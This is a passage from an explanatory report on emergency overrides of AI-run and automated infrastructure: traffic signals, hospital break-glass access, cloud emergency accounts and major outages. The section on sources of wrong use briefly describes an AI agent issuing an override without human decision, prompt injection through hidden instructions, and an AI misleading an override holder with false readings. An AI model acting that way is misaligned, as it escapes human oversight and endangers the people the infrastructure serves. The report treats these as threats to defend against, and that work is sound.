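# Emergency override of AI-run infrastructure: who holds it, and how it is kept from impostors and from the AI

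## What an emergency override is and the two ways it can fail

An emergency override is a command that takes precedence over a system's automatic control or its normal access rules. Railways, hospitals, power companies and traffic departments used such commands long before anyone put AI in charge of equipment. For example, suppose a fire engine on its way to a call is approaching a junction where software sets the signal timings. The software is giving the green to the cross street, which has the longer queue. The engine sends a request ahead, and the signal breaks off its sequence, turns the cross street red and gives the engine a green. Once the engine is through, the software takes over again. Traffic engineers call this preemption.

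In this scene, the fire service is the holder, the person or body entitled to use the override. The city's traffic department is the operator, the organisation that runs the infrastructure from day to day. Holder and operator are often different bodies, so the operator's equipment has to recognise people the operator does not employ.

That recognition takes two checks. Authentication checks that a command or login comes from the party it claims to come from, such as a fire engine. Authorisation determines what an authenticated party may do. FireRescue1's *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (2026) describes a dispute over authorisation alone. The city's new system gives fire trucks priority at junctions, but the city has not made ambulances holders of the override, although nobody doubts their identity. Ambulance officials object that the system would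 also speed their response to critical patients and reduce crashes.

Even a genuine fire engine's override is subject to interlocks, which are built-in limits that no command is allowed to exceed. At a junction, the obvious interlock is that two conflicting streets never have a green light at the same time. If the software has to be removed from control altogether, the signals need a fallback mode, the simpler way a system runs without AI or automatic control. For traffic lights, that can be a fixed timetable. If the network is down, the holder needs a separate channel, a route for the override that still works when the overridden system or its network has failed. A police officer directing traffic by hand is a very old example. An audit log, which the user cannot alter, records who used the override, when and for what, so that somebody can find out afterwards what happened.

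Even with better software, emergency overrides are still needed. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) note in *Virtual Traffic Police* that adaptive traffic signals often struggle with crashes, road maintenance and other things their designers did not foresee, and that traffic police typically have to intervene manually.

### Where AI advises and where it controls

How much an override matters depends on what the AI is allowed to do. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies issued guidance titled *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. ("Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment.) The guidance separates passive AI, which makes recommendations that engineers can put through their usual approval process, from active AI, which directly influences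 control. The agencies urge caution with active AI because a problem can escalate before the staff know about it, and they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

When an AI only advises, no override is needed, because a person who disagrees can leave things as they are. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) describes Green Light, which models traffic from Google Maps data and recommends changes to existing traffic signal plans. City engineers decide whether to make the changes. In May 2025 the project covered 114 junctions in Boston and was live in 18 cities. According to heise online's *Traffic control*, engineers in Manchester repeatedly ignored the recommendations, which were meant to minimise stops, because the engineers sometimes set lights to favour buses or to slow commuters down in residential streets.

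In Beijing, the software changes the signals itself. Qianlong's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), a local news report, describes a system at 19 junctions in Haidian district that can produce about 200 signal plans within 50 seconds and lengthens the green at congested junctions by 1 to 15 seconds on its own. The report does not specify whether 15 seconds is an interlock or just the software's usual range, which would matter a good deal in an emergency. Automation goes further at 62 junctions in Chaoyang district. People's Daily Online's *「AI交通警察」が管理する北京の道路で信号待ちが大幅減少* (2026) describes five AI agents working there in a closed loop. One diagnoses the traffic around the clock, another generates new timings, a third carries them out, and the other two coordinate and evaluate. On an off-peak round trip along Chaoyang Road, which passes signals 58 times, a driver now stops at 7 or 8 red lights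 instead of 18 or 19. This benefit comes from removing the pause in which an engineer in Manchester could have rejected the change.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a city's AI is an adviser or a controller. The Shanghai government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) credits a model at 360 junctions with raising average speeds by 12.9 percent through its ability to "generate optimal solutions", which could describe either.

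The electricity sector looks more cautious. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the operator of most of the Texas grid was using AI in August 2025 to forecast how much charge the state's batteries would hold and how much power large flexible customers would draw, and was developing a detector for pricing errors. Using AI to recommend emergency measures, such as cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the grid, was only a possible later use, and control-room staff would still make the decision. Even so, AI is moving towards the control room. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support staff in real time.

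### Two failures, and four sources of the second

An override fails if nobody can use it when they need it, or if the wrong party can use it.

The first failure usually has mundane causes, such as a sleeping holder, an expired credential, or phones knocked out by the same storm that caused the emergency. An override can also go through and still not help, for example if the staff of a water plant remove the AI but none of them remembers how to run the plant by hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of this loss of manual skills. They advise operators to build in a way back to traditional automation or manual control, and to include in their incident plans how to bypass or replace the AI. Another cause, specific to automated systems, is that the override may have to pass through the software it is meant to displace. If that software has crashed, someone has tampered with it, or an AI has permission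 to change it, the command may never arrive.

The second failure, wrong use, has four sources. They need separate treatment because a defence against one can be worthless against another.

An impostor is anyone who issues an override while pretending to be a holder. They may use a stolen credential or imitate a signal that the equipment accepts without enough checking. Authentication is the defence against impostors, who are usually the only threat people have in mind when they talk about "securing" an override.

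An insider is an authorized holder, or someone on the operator's staff, who uses the override for private ends. Authentication does not stop insiders, because both the credential and the person are genuine. The remaining defenses are to limit what each holder may do, require a second person, and keep an audit log that the insider knows about and cannot edit.

An authorized person can also make an honest mistake, such as stopping the wrong train or acting on a faulty reading. The threat of punishment will not deter someone who thinks they are doing the right thing. Interlocks help because they work regardless of what that person believes.

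The fourth source is the AI itself. An AI agent that works with a staff member's permissions may be able to issue an override during a task without any human deciding to. An outsider may also cause this through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. CISA and ASD's ACSC list prompt injection among the risks to equipment that AI helps to run. An AI can also mislead an override holder with false information that makes an override look necessary. The agencies note that such systems can make up plausible readings, and they think large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Wei and colleagues, however, found police intervention slow and laborious, and they propose a language-model agent to do some of that work, which would mean relying partly on AI to step in when automation fails.

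An AI's actions can be hard to tell apart from a person's. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine, so that an investigator can see which of them acted. Many operators still seem some way from doing this. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what information an AI had used, what it had done and why.

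### Why curing one failure feeds the other

Having more holders and more ways to reach the system helps when one holder can't be reached, but each addition enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider, an insider or a program could interfere. A two-person rule guards against wrong use by requiring at least two holders to agree before an override takes effect. But the rule also increases the chance that someone whose agreement is needed will be unavailable in an emergency.

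Some made-up numbers show how steep the trade-off is. Suppose an operator has three override holders. Each is reachable 90% of the time and has a 1% chance of having a credential stolen, and all these events are independent.

Suppose there are three holders, and each independently has a 10% chance of being out of reach and a 1% chance of having their credential stolen. If any one holder can act alone, the override is unavailable only when all three are out of reach, a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But a thief needs only one credential, and the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.99³, about 3%. If all three must agree, the chance that a thief gets every credential is one in a million, but the chance that the operator can reach every holder is only 0.9³, or 72.9%. Requiring any two of the three puts both the risk of theft and the risk of unavailability between these extremes.

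| Rule | Override available | Open to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | about 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | about 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

The availability column gives a chance per emergency, while the theft column gives a chance per period, say a year, so the two can't be compared directly. Two out of three cuts the risk of abuse a hundredfold and lowers availability by less than three percentage points, but that drop applies to every emergency. Suppose the operator has ten emergencies a year. Under the any-one rule, it will be without an override about once a century and open to abuse about once in 34 years. Under two out of three, it will be open to abuse only about once in 3,400 years, but without an override about once every three and a half years.

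So the two-person rule prevents about 0.03 abuses a year, if every theft leads to one, and causes about 0.27 missed overrides. On these figures, it is worth having only if an abuse does more than about nine times as much harm as a missed override. That seems easy to believe of a command that could black out a city, but not of one that changes a red light for a fire engine. The calculation also leaves out delay, and a driver a hundred metres from the junction cannot wait for a second person to approve the override.

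The shakiest assumption is that the three holders fail independently. Suppose one login system issues all three credentials, and an intruder has a 1% chance of breaking into it. Whoever controls that system can impersonate as many holders as the rule requires, so the chance of abuse under the all-three rule is about one in a hundred instead of one in a million. The shared system also reduces availability. If it is down 1% of the time, availability under even the any-one rule drops from 99.9% to about 98.9%, which makes the operator eleven times as likely to have no override.

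People do not fail independently either. Three holders who can each be reached nine days in ten may all be unreachable in the same flood, just when the operator needs them, which is the argument for a separate channel. A second holder also adds little protection against an honest mistake if both are looking at the same incorrect display or the same AI summary.

### Stopping, steering and opening access

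The harm someone could do by abusing an override depends on whether it stops a system, steers it, or opens access to it.

A stop command in the wrong hands causes disruption, and how much harm follows depends on whether the stopped state is safe. A train standing on the track is mostly a nuisance, but a hospital without electricity is much more serious. The harm also depends on what stops. Removing an AI from a water plant should leave the plant running in its fallback mode, whereas stopping the plant leaves people without water. People use "kill switch" for both. A government's shutdown order against an AI company is also a kind of stop command, though it comes from a court or an official instead of a control room. False stops at least tend to be easy to notice, because something that was running no longer is.

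With a steering override, the wrong party can choose what the system does next, which is a greater power than halting it. Signal preemption is a mild case because the impostor only gets a green light while everyone else waits, and an interlock prevents conflicting greens. Without that interlock, the same command could cause a collision. The interlocks therefore limit how much damage a steering override can do, and authentication only affects how often someone gets to try.

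Using an override to open access does not in itself change what any machine is doing. A doctor can use an emergency login to read an unconscious patient's records, and a snooping colleague can use the same login to read about a neighbour. The harm in the second case is disclosure, which nobody can undo and which the victim may never notice. Since no alarm sounds and no machine stops, the audit log may be the only sign that anything happened, and it helps only if somebody reads it. Access can also be a first step towards control, since someone who gets into an administrator's account may be able to stop or steer whatever that account controls.

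## Break-glass access to patient records in hospitals

Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses normal permissions and leaves a record for later review. The name refers to the pane of glass over a fire alarm, which anyone can break, though not without being noticed.

Hospitals had a cruder form of break-glass access before they had computers. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2006) describes how a member of staff could walk into the paper records room and read anything there. The only risk was that somebody would notice and find it suspicious. Electronic records let a hospital refuse a particular person a particular file and log who opens each file. Break-glass access replaces the refusal with a warning and relies on the log.

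### Why hospitals let staff past the rules

Suppose a man arrives unconscious at an emergency department, and his record, held by another department, lists an allergy to the drug the doctor is about to give him. If the software won't let her open the record because she has no connection to this patient, he could die from the drug.

Better rules would not fully solve this, because patients move between departments and their diagnoses change. For this reason, Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), puts availability ahead of privacy in a crisis. According to Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, Røstad contrasts hospitals with other safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling and nuclear plants. When in doubt, hospitals allow access, while most of the other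 systems refuse it.

Refusals also obstruct routine work. In a 2008 survey that Hystad cites, 26.5% of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers said that a lack of access had kept them from doing a task. The survey did not count harmed patients, so the claim that refusing access can kill a patient is based on reasoning rather than a known number of deaths.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to have "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020, 45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii)). It lets each hospital choose the method. The preceding provision requires every user to have a unique name or number, which any later review depends on.

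In January 2025 the US health department proposed a revision of the Security Rule. *HIPAA Security Rule Redline* (2025), a mark-up of the changes by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, defines "access" to expressly include deleting and transmitting data. eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the continuously updated online text of the regulation, still has the unrevised wording.

### From refusal to review

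A 2005 Portuguese law restricts access to genetic information to a defined group of health professionals. Portugal's second-largest hospital, São João in Porto, took more than four years to build that restriction into its record system. *From Legislation to Practice* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) describes the result.

When a logged-in doctor clicks on a report, the software checks whether the report carries a genetic label and whether the doctor belongs to the authorised group, which began with 11 members. If the report has the label and the doctor is not in the group, a warning appears instead of the report. It says that the report contains genetic information, that the doctor has no permission to see it, and that going ahead may have consequences. To continue, the doctor has to choose one of two ready-made reasons (the matter is urgent, or the doctor should belong to the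 group) or write one. The software then opens the report.

The audit log records the time, the session, the report, the doctor's decision and the reason, even if the doctor backs out. Under the hospital's regulations, reproduced in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (Ferreira, 2010), the clinical board gets a weekly email listing the accesses, and the system records that somebody has acknowledged reading it.

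Nobody has to approve the access in advance, so the override takes the doctor only a few seconds. Every doctor in effect holds the override, so nobody has to find a holder in a hurry, but the hospital relies almost entirely on the later review to deal with misuse.

Other systems add more safeguards. Hystad lists retyping the password, a time limit, and a separate override for each part of the record. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a tighter limit, with software that would infer the kind of emergency and release only the relevant records. A snoop would see less, but if the software mistook a stroke for a simple fall, the doctor would again be refused information she needs.

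### A third answer besides yes and no

Most hospital software uses role-based access control, in which permissions belong to roles such as "surgeon" or "ward nurse" and people acquire them by holding the role. When a user asks to open a file, such a system can grant the request or deny it. Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, add a third answer, which amounts to "no, unless you break the glass". Ferreira's thesis defines the check as a function:

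session × operation × object → {grant, deny, break-glass} × set of obligations

The session identifies the user and their role, the operation could be reading, and the object is the record. Obligations are things the software must do when it answers, such as emailing a manager.

The model must also store a variable for each kind of access that users can obtain by breaking the glass. The variable is false until someone does so. When a doctor breaks the glass, the variable becomes true, the software carries out the obligations, and the doctor's original request is granted in the ordinary way. The variable returns to false after a set time or number of accesses, or when an authorised person resets it. The model can still deny access outright, so a hospital can let doctors break the glass and keep clerks out altogether.

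An administrator decides how much access each use of break-glass opens, and this is easy to get wrong. The setting can cover one role reading one record for 30 minutes. It can also cover the whole record for a day, so that one doctor's emergency opens it to everyone else with permission to break the glass on it. Those later readers see no warning and give no reason, which leaves a reviewer with much less information.

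### Permit first, review later

The general idea came from computer security. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, calls it optimistic access control, and a companion paper by Povey has the title "Optimistic security". The example is an employee with a deadline who comes in early, finds the printer misconfigured and can't reach an administrator. (Companies now keep emergency administrator accounts for more serious versions of this problem.)

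Povey divides actions into legitimate ones, which the system allows, dangerous ones, which it blocks, and questionable ones, which go beyond the user's normal permissions but may well be justified. An optimistic system permits questionable actions, logs them and lets an administrator reverse them later. A questionable action may therefore run only if there is a second action, certified in advance, that returns the data to a valid state. The log must hold everything needed to reverse the action, and users must be able to add entries but not change existing ones.

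The scheme assumes that users usually act properly, that they seldom need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair any damage. Povey names health care as a setting where it may be better to "clean up the mess later".

Povey's approach makes sense for changes to a record, because staff can restore an entry that somebody wrongly altered, provided nobody has already treated the patient based on the alteration. But hospital staff use break-glass access mostly to read records, and once a colleague has read a diagnosis, that can't be undone. Hospitals therefore use Povey's approach without its main safeguard, the ability to undo an action. They are left with deterrence, hoping that staff won't snoop if they know that their names are in a log and that somebody reads it.

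### Too many exceptions to read

Exceptional access became routine in Norway. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed access logs from a hospital record system that relied heavily on it. The study found that staff used it too often and too widely for it to count as an exception, and that the log was too large to audit. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a 2021 review, gives second-hand figures from a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users, or 12,298 people, had authorised themselves to open patient records. They had opened about half of 100,000 records this way.

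Hystad also reports a log study by Røstad of eight hospitals in central Norway, whose staff used a general override 54,096 times in one month. This override is for staff who have a good reason to look at a record but whose reason the software doesn't recognise. Norwegian systems usually have a separate override for emergencies, and few of the 54,096 uses were emergencies. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 4,500 hours, which is a month's full-time work for 28 people.

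Norwegian guidance does treat the emergency override separately from the general one. According to *Fact sheet 14*, staff must justify each emergency use and the hospital must follow it up as a departure from routine. Hospitals can't realistically do this for the general override, and people stop noticing a warning they see every day. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, the general override accounted for about 15% of all documents opened, and a third of its most frequent users did not consciously choose the reason they gave. Reviewing such reasons would achieve little even if a hospital had the 28 people.

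One remedy is to fit ordinary permissions more closely to the work. Under decision-based access, a surgeon who orders a check-up a year ahead also opens the record to whichever doctor will carry it out. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study, found that checking even a few percent of a large hospital's override log would be a very large job under role-based rules, and that decision-based access would probably help. Hystad later studied Sørlandet, a Norwegian hospital trust that had introduced decision-based access in 2012, and found that staff were still using exceptions extensively and that nobody was systematically following up the logs.

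The numbers in Porto are far smaller because the override there applies only to genetic reports. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted 5,608 attempts by unauthorised users between May 2009 and December 2012. Users went ahead after the warning in 55% of cases, or about 16 times a week, which a clinical board could easily review.

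The log does not show why the 45% stopped at the warning. Some were probably snoops whom it scared off. Other doctors may have clicked on a genetic report by chance, since the system does not mark these reports in advance, and then lost interest. Farinha and colleagues suspected that some users at first took the warning for a software error and tried several times in a row. A few may have needed the report and gone without it, which is the harm the override is meant to prevent.

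A before-and-after comparison in Ferreira's thesis also can't establish whether the override's warning reduced unauthorised accesses. Over eight months with the override, unauthorised accesses equalled 14% of the number of genetic reports in the system, down from 25% in the same months a year earlier. But the number of reports had doubled, and unauthorised accesses rose from about 480 to 562. Demand may have grown along with the reports, so the warning could still have kept the total lower than it would otherwise have been.

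### What the log can say about snooping

Even a short log helps only if the reviewer knows who was at the keyboard and can judge whether they had a good reason. The log identifies only the login, so if a doctor walks away from an open terminal, the next person can read records under the doctor's name. This is why it matters that the US rule also covers automatic logoff.

The reasons people gave for using the override are harder to assess. Ferreira and colleagues looked separately at the three people in Porto who used it most. One gave urgency as the reason in 134 of 137 accesses. Another claimed to belong to the authorised group in all 131. The third wrote in 124 of 126 that they had requested the patient's test.

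The hospital had a list of the group's members, so checking the second person's claim would take a minute. Somebody should then have either added this person to the list or told them to stop. Yet the pattern was the same in 2011–12 as in 2009–10, so managers seem not to have acted on the weekly emails, at least in this case, even though there were few enough to check. In 2006, before the system was fully in use, Ferreira and colleagues had already asked what would happen if managers got too many notifications and didn't bother to check them.

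The log does not prove that any of the three was snooping. The best evidence that hospital staff snoop comes from surveys and interviews. In the Norwegian survey of 395 staff, 17.6% admitted to having read patient records at least once out of curiosity or for another reason they considered improper. In a later survey at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% of 264 respondents admitted to reading records without a professional reason. At a Swedish university hospital, 40 of 41 interviewees said that colleagues did this. The two Norwegian figures are probably too low, since people tend to under-report their own misconduct.

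The possibility of review had not deterred these people. After inspecting the Bergen hospital trust, Norway's health supervision authority plausibly attributed this to the low risk of being caught or punished, since there were so many lookups and no technology for picking out the improper ones.

Much of this snooping probably involved no override. In the Oslo survey, 51.9% of respondents agreed at least partly that they could see confidential information about patients for whom they had no responsibility. Strict rules can make this worse. Staff at Sørlandet complained that the exceptions were cumbersome, so the hospital gave them wider ordinary access than it had wanted to. That makes the override log shorter and easier to review, but it also lets curious employees open more records without seeing a warning or giving a reason.

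Software can do some of the work of reviewing access logs. Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million log records in one week, and that hospitals commonly checked their logs only after a complaint or to protect famous patients. Their method searches the hospital's data for a legitimate reason for each access, such as an appointment, and leaves the unexplained ones for a person to review. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), the method could explain over 94% of accesses. If that share held for the whole Michigan log, up to 240,000 records a week would still be unexplained. An explained access may also be improper, since someone snooping on a patient may have a legitimate reason to be on the ward. The 2026 paper adds that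 early work on detecting misuse lacked validated measures of success.

Reviewing a small sample of overrides is a reasonable defence against habitual snooping but almost none against a single improper lookup. Suppose that reviewers sample 2% of overrides and recognise one in five of the improper ones they see (both figures are invented). Someone who looks up a neighbour once has a 1 in 250 chance of being caught, while someone who makes 100 improper lookups has a chance of about one in three.

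### Applying the hospital method to physical commands

A physical command can easily fall into the second group, because a single wrong use may be enough to cause serious harm. Control rooms seldom cut off a district's electricity, so somebody can examine every instance. Fire crews request green lights every day, so traffic departments are closer to the position of the Norwegian hospitals, and examining every request is harder.

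It is harder to be certain who used an infrastructure override than who opened a hospital record. If equipment accepts a signal from a type of vehicle instead of a named person, the log may show when and where the signal was used but not whom to question. An impostor who uses a stolen credential is logged under someone else's name. The threat of losing a career doesn't deter an AI agent, and if the agent works under an employee's login, the employee may be blamed.

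Strictly speaking, deterrence does not require that the harm be reversible. It depends on the chance of getting caught and on the penalty. Reversibility matters for the cases that deterrence fails to prevent, and hospitals accept some irreversible harm because refusing a doctor could be worse. A small calculation shows when that is reasonable. Let p be the share of override requests that are improper, W the harm from allowing an improper one, and R the harm from refusing a proper one. Permitting first beats refusing everyone when

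p × W < (1 − p) × R

Later review can lower p through deterrence, and it can lower W if some of the harm can be reversed. With patient records, W is a breach of one person's privacy and R may be a death, so a hospital can tolerate a good deal of snooping before refusal becomes the better policy. If misusing a command does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a genuine request, permitting first is worthwhile only if fewer than about one request in 1,000 is improper. Review also can't lower W after a collision, because no administrator can reverse the damage.

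Even that threshold is hard to rely on against an outside attacker. Hospital staff misuse the override at a fairly steady rate, which a hospital can try to estimate and reduce, but an outside attacker chooses when to strike, may live abroad, and needs to succeed only once. Commands of this kind therefore need a safeguard that acts before the equipment responds, such as an interlock or a second holder's approval.

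Allowing a stop command first and reviewing it afterward works well if the machine is safe when stopped and somebody can restart it within minutes. That is why escalators have a stop button that any passenger can press without logging in or giving a reason.

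## Emergency administrator accounts in cloud and network operations

Many organisations run on computers they rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Their administrators control these computers remotely and normally log in through an identity provider, a central service that confirms who someone is for other systems. If the identity provider breaks, administrators may be unable to log in to fix the problem, so organisations keep a few emergency administrator accounts that work without it. Engineers call these break-glass accounts too, but they give much more power than a hospital's break-glass access to a patient's record. Someone logged in to one can often change or delete everything the organisation keeps in the cloud, including other people's accounts.

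### How administrators lose access

Microsoft describes several kinds of lockout in its guidance for Entra, its login service. The identity provider may crash. A mobile network may fail, so administrators can't receive the phone calls or text messages they use to confirm their logins. The last person with full rights may leave, and somebody then disables their account.

In one of Microsoft's cases, a company locks itself out through its own security settings, without any equipment failing. To leave attackers less to steal, a company can give its administrators no standing rights. An administrator then requests rights when a job requires them, and a colleague approves the request. If the company does this for every administrator and names no approvers, Entra treats the administrators whose rights are currently active as the approvers. When nobody's rights are active, nobody can approve a request.

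*SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a more ordinary example. An identity provider is down for four hours, and a surge of customers during the outage requires somebody to raise the limit on how many servers a service may use. The servers are working, but nobody can log in to change the setting.

These accounts attract attackers because they have the highest rights and skip some of the usual checks, which are the same features that make them useful in a lockout. They also sit idle for months, so no regular user is there to notice a strange login. AWS's *Break glass access* recommends keeping the emergency users in an organisation's management account, which is exempt from the limits that administrators can impose on all the other accounts.

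### What the cloud companies recommend

Microsoft, AWS and Oracle all publish advice on how to set these accounts up. They agree on a good deal.

| | Microsoft | AWS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Two or more | At least two | A dedicated user |
| Proof of identity | Passkey or certificate, unlike the method administrators normally use | Password and hardware key | Password and hardware key, or an app with biometric protection |
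| Custody | Fireproof safes in separate places | One person has the password, another the key | One person has the password, another the key |
| Rights | Full and always active | A role in every account that can bypass set controls | Only what recovery needs |
| Alerts | On every use, followed by a review | On use, especially outside a declared emergency | On every use, treated as a security incident |
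| Tests | At least every 90 days | Periodic, as part of incident exercises | Scheduled drills |

A passkey is a credential that stays on a physical device, such as a small security key, so there is no password that an impostor could trick someone into revealing.

In June 2024, Microsoft was still advising customers to exempt at least one emergency account from phone-based multi-factor login, which requires a second proof besides the password. The exemption made sense because a phone check fails when the phone network does. Microsoft described customers who split a long password into two or three parts, wrote them on separate pieces of paper and locked them in separate safes. Then, as the security company NVISO (2024) warned, Microsoft made multi-factor login compulsory for its administration websites from 15 October 2024, with no exception for emergency accounts. A security key kept in a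 safe doesn't need a phone network, so an organisation can now have the stronger login without much extra risk of a lockout.

The guides still disagree about the other checks. Many companies use conditional access policies, which block a login unless it meets certain conditions, such as coming from a company laptop. Microsoft tells customers to exclude emergency accounts from every policy that could block them, and to keep the accounts' rights permanently active. Britive's *Break Glass Account Management Best Practices* (2024), written by a vendor of access-management software, recommends applying conditional access and removing permanent rights where possible. Permanent rights are what a thief wants, but temporary rights depend on somebody to grant them, and a conditional access policy depends on the systems that evaluate the conditions. An account with both restrictions can therefore fail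 in the same emergency as the ordinary accounts.

AWS partly avoids this by reserving the emergency users for failures of the identity provider itself. If the provider works but nobody with the right permissions is available, AWS suggests an urgent, temporary change that adds somebody to a group prepared in advance. This keeps the most powerful credentials out of the more common kind of emergency.

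The providers also differ on who should hold the credentials. AWS and Oracle describe a two-person rule, in which one person holds the password and another holds the key, so neither can log in alone. Microsoft wants several members of the administration team to have access to the credentials, which makes it easier to find a holder at night but relies more on each holder's honesty. It also allows companies to give each administrator a separate emergency account, so that the login record shows who logged in, which it can't do for a shared account. AWS's solution is to keep the shared password in a digital vault and check the vault's log to see who took it out.

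There seems to be no agreed interval for replacing the credentials. Microsoft's workshop material *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends replacing them every 90 days and immediately after staff changes, while Oracle recommends at least once a year and whenever a custodian changes roles. A password also needs replacing after each use, because whoever typed it may still know it, but a hardware key can be returned to the safe and reused.

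Microsoft's workshop material also warns that without these tests, an organisation may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired, that someone has disabled the accounts, or that the alerts don't work. AWS reports on a migration in which a team first confirmed that emergency access worked in more than 50 accounts, and no lockouts followed. Testing first was sensible, but the migration is weak evidence that the access works in an emergency, since the team never needed it. Evidence from real emergencies is less favourable.

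### Outages that shut out the repair crew

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's staff were doing routine maintenance on the network that connects its data centres. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to measure the network's spare capacity instead disconnected every data centre. Facebook had a tool to block such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping the command.

A second failure followed. Facebook's name servers, which other computers use to find its services, stop advertising their addresses when they lose contact with the data centres. This usually helps by steering traffic away from a faulty site, but this time the name servers had lost contact with every data centre, so they all stopped at the same time. Many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages relied on the same name servers and stopped working too.

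Facebook had a separate "out-of-band" network, but that was also down, and Facebook does not explain why. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, which were hard to enter by design. The routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to the Meta engineer Richard (2022) in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

Facebook acknowledged that its own security measures had slowed the repair, but argued that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This is probably right for a social network, but it is harder to defend for a company that carries emergency calls.

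On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, deleted a filter from some of its routers while tidying up their settings. This let a flood of routing data reach the core of the network, which crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including calls to 9-1-1. Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, later published Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review of what went wrong.

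Rogers had a management network for repairing its equipment, but it ran over the same core. When the core crashed, remote staff could not reach the routers. Rogers had no backup line from another company to its operations centre, so it sent staff to the sites. Staff also had trouble talking to each other because their phones were on Rogers, and the company eventually sent them SIM cards from its competitors.

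The outage lasted 26 hours, and engineers took about 14 of them to find the cause. For much of that time they lacked the error logs from the failed routers, and Rogers had made several other changes that night, so they didn't know which one to undo. An emergency administrator account would have been little help, because a credential is useful only to someone who can connect to the equipment that accepts it.

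An automated risk assessment also contributed. Rogers first rated the whole seven-phase upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went smoothly, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to "low" for the sixth, so the change that caused the outage didn't need laboratory testing or approval from senior staff.

Rogers has since built a management network that is physically separate from the one customers use. It also bought backup connections from other companies and gave its crisis staff phones that work on other networks. The regulator, CRTC, wrote in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that the measures had addressed the cause, and that Rogers had confirmed carrying out Xona Partners' further recommendations.

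Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up a large number of websites, had two global outages in late 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that in both cases the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. During the first outage, the tool that checks whether a visitor is human also stopped working. Cloudflare used this tool on its own login page, so customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings unless they had set up a separate credential for software.

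By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built backup authorisation routes for 18 important services, and on 7 April more than 200 staff practised using them. The company had concluded that its earlier emergency routes were open to too few people and gave access to too few tools. This is some evidence against Oracle's advice to give an emergency account only the rights that recovery needs. Following that advice requires predicting what a recovery will need, and Cloudflare, despite its expertise, had underestimated it. The new routes also increase the attack surface, because more people can now use more powerful emergency tools.

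### Google's red button

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 went better, at least at first. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), posted by Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

Every request to Google's cloud passes through a program that checks whether the customer is entitled to make it. In late May, Google added a new type of check to this program. The new code had a flaw that wasn't triggered until 12 June, when a policy with blank fields entered the system. The policy spread around the world within seconds, and the program began crashing everywhere.

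Google's engineers had included a "red button" in the new code, a switch that turned off only that check.

| Time since the start | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the problem |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | It had taken effect everywhere, and smaller regions were recovering |
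| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The last large region recovered |

The notice was late because the outage had also taken down the page where Google reports outages. Some customers' monitoring also ran on Google's cloud, so it gave them no warning either.

Even a prepared button took half an hour to use once the engineers knew what was wrong. After it took effect, so many copies of the program restarted at once in the largest regions that they overloaded the database they all read from. Facebook faced a similar danger in 2021, when restoring all its services at once could have caused new crashes or damaged electrical systems. It avoided this by restoring them gradually, as its staff had practised in drills.

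The red button only partly explains why Google was faster than Rogers. Google's engineers apparently could still connect to the machines they had to change, while Rogers's engineers could not. A red button also helps only with a failure that somebody foresaw, so an organisation still needs people with broad powers to handle everything else. But where such a button exists, it is much safer to hand out than an administrator account. A thief who got hold of Google's button could have done little harm, because it switches off only one check, whereas an administrator account would allow far more.

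### A stolen administrator account

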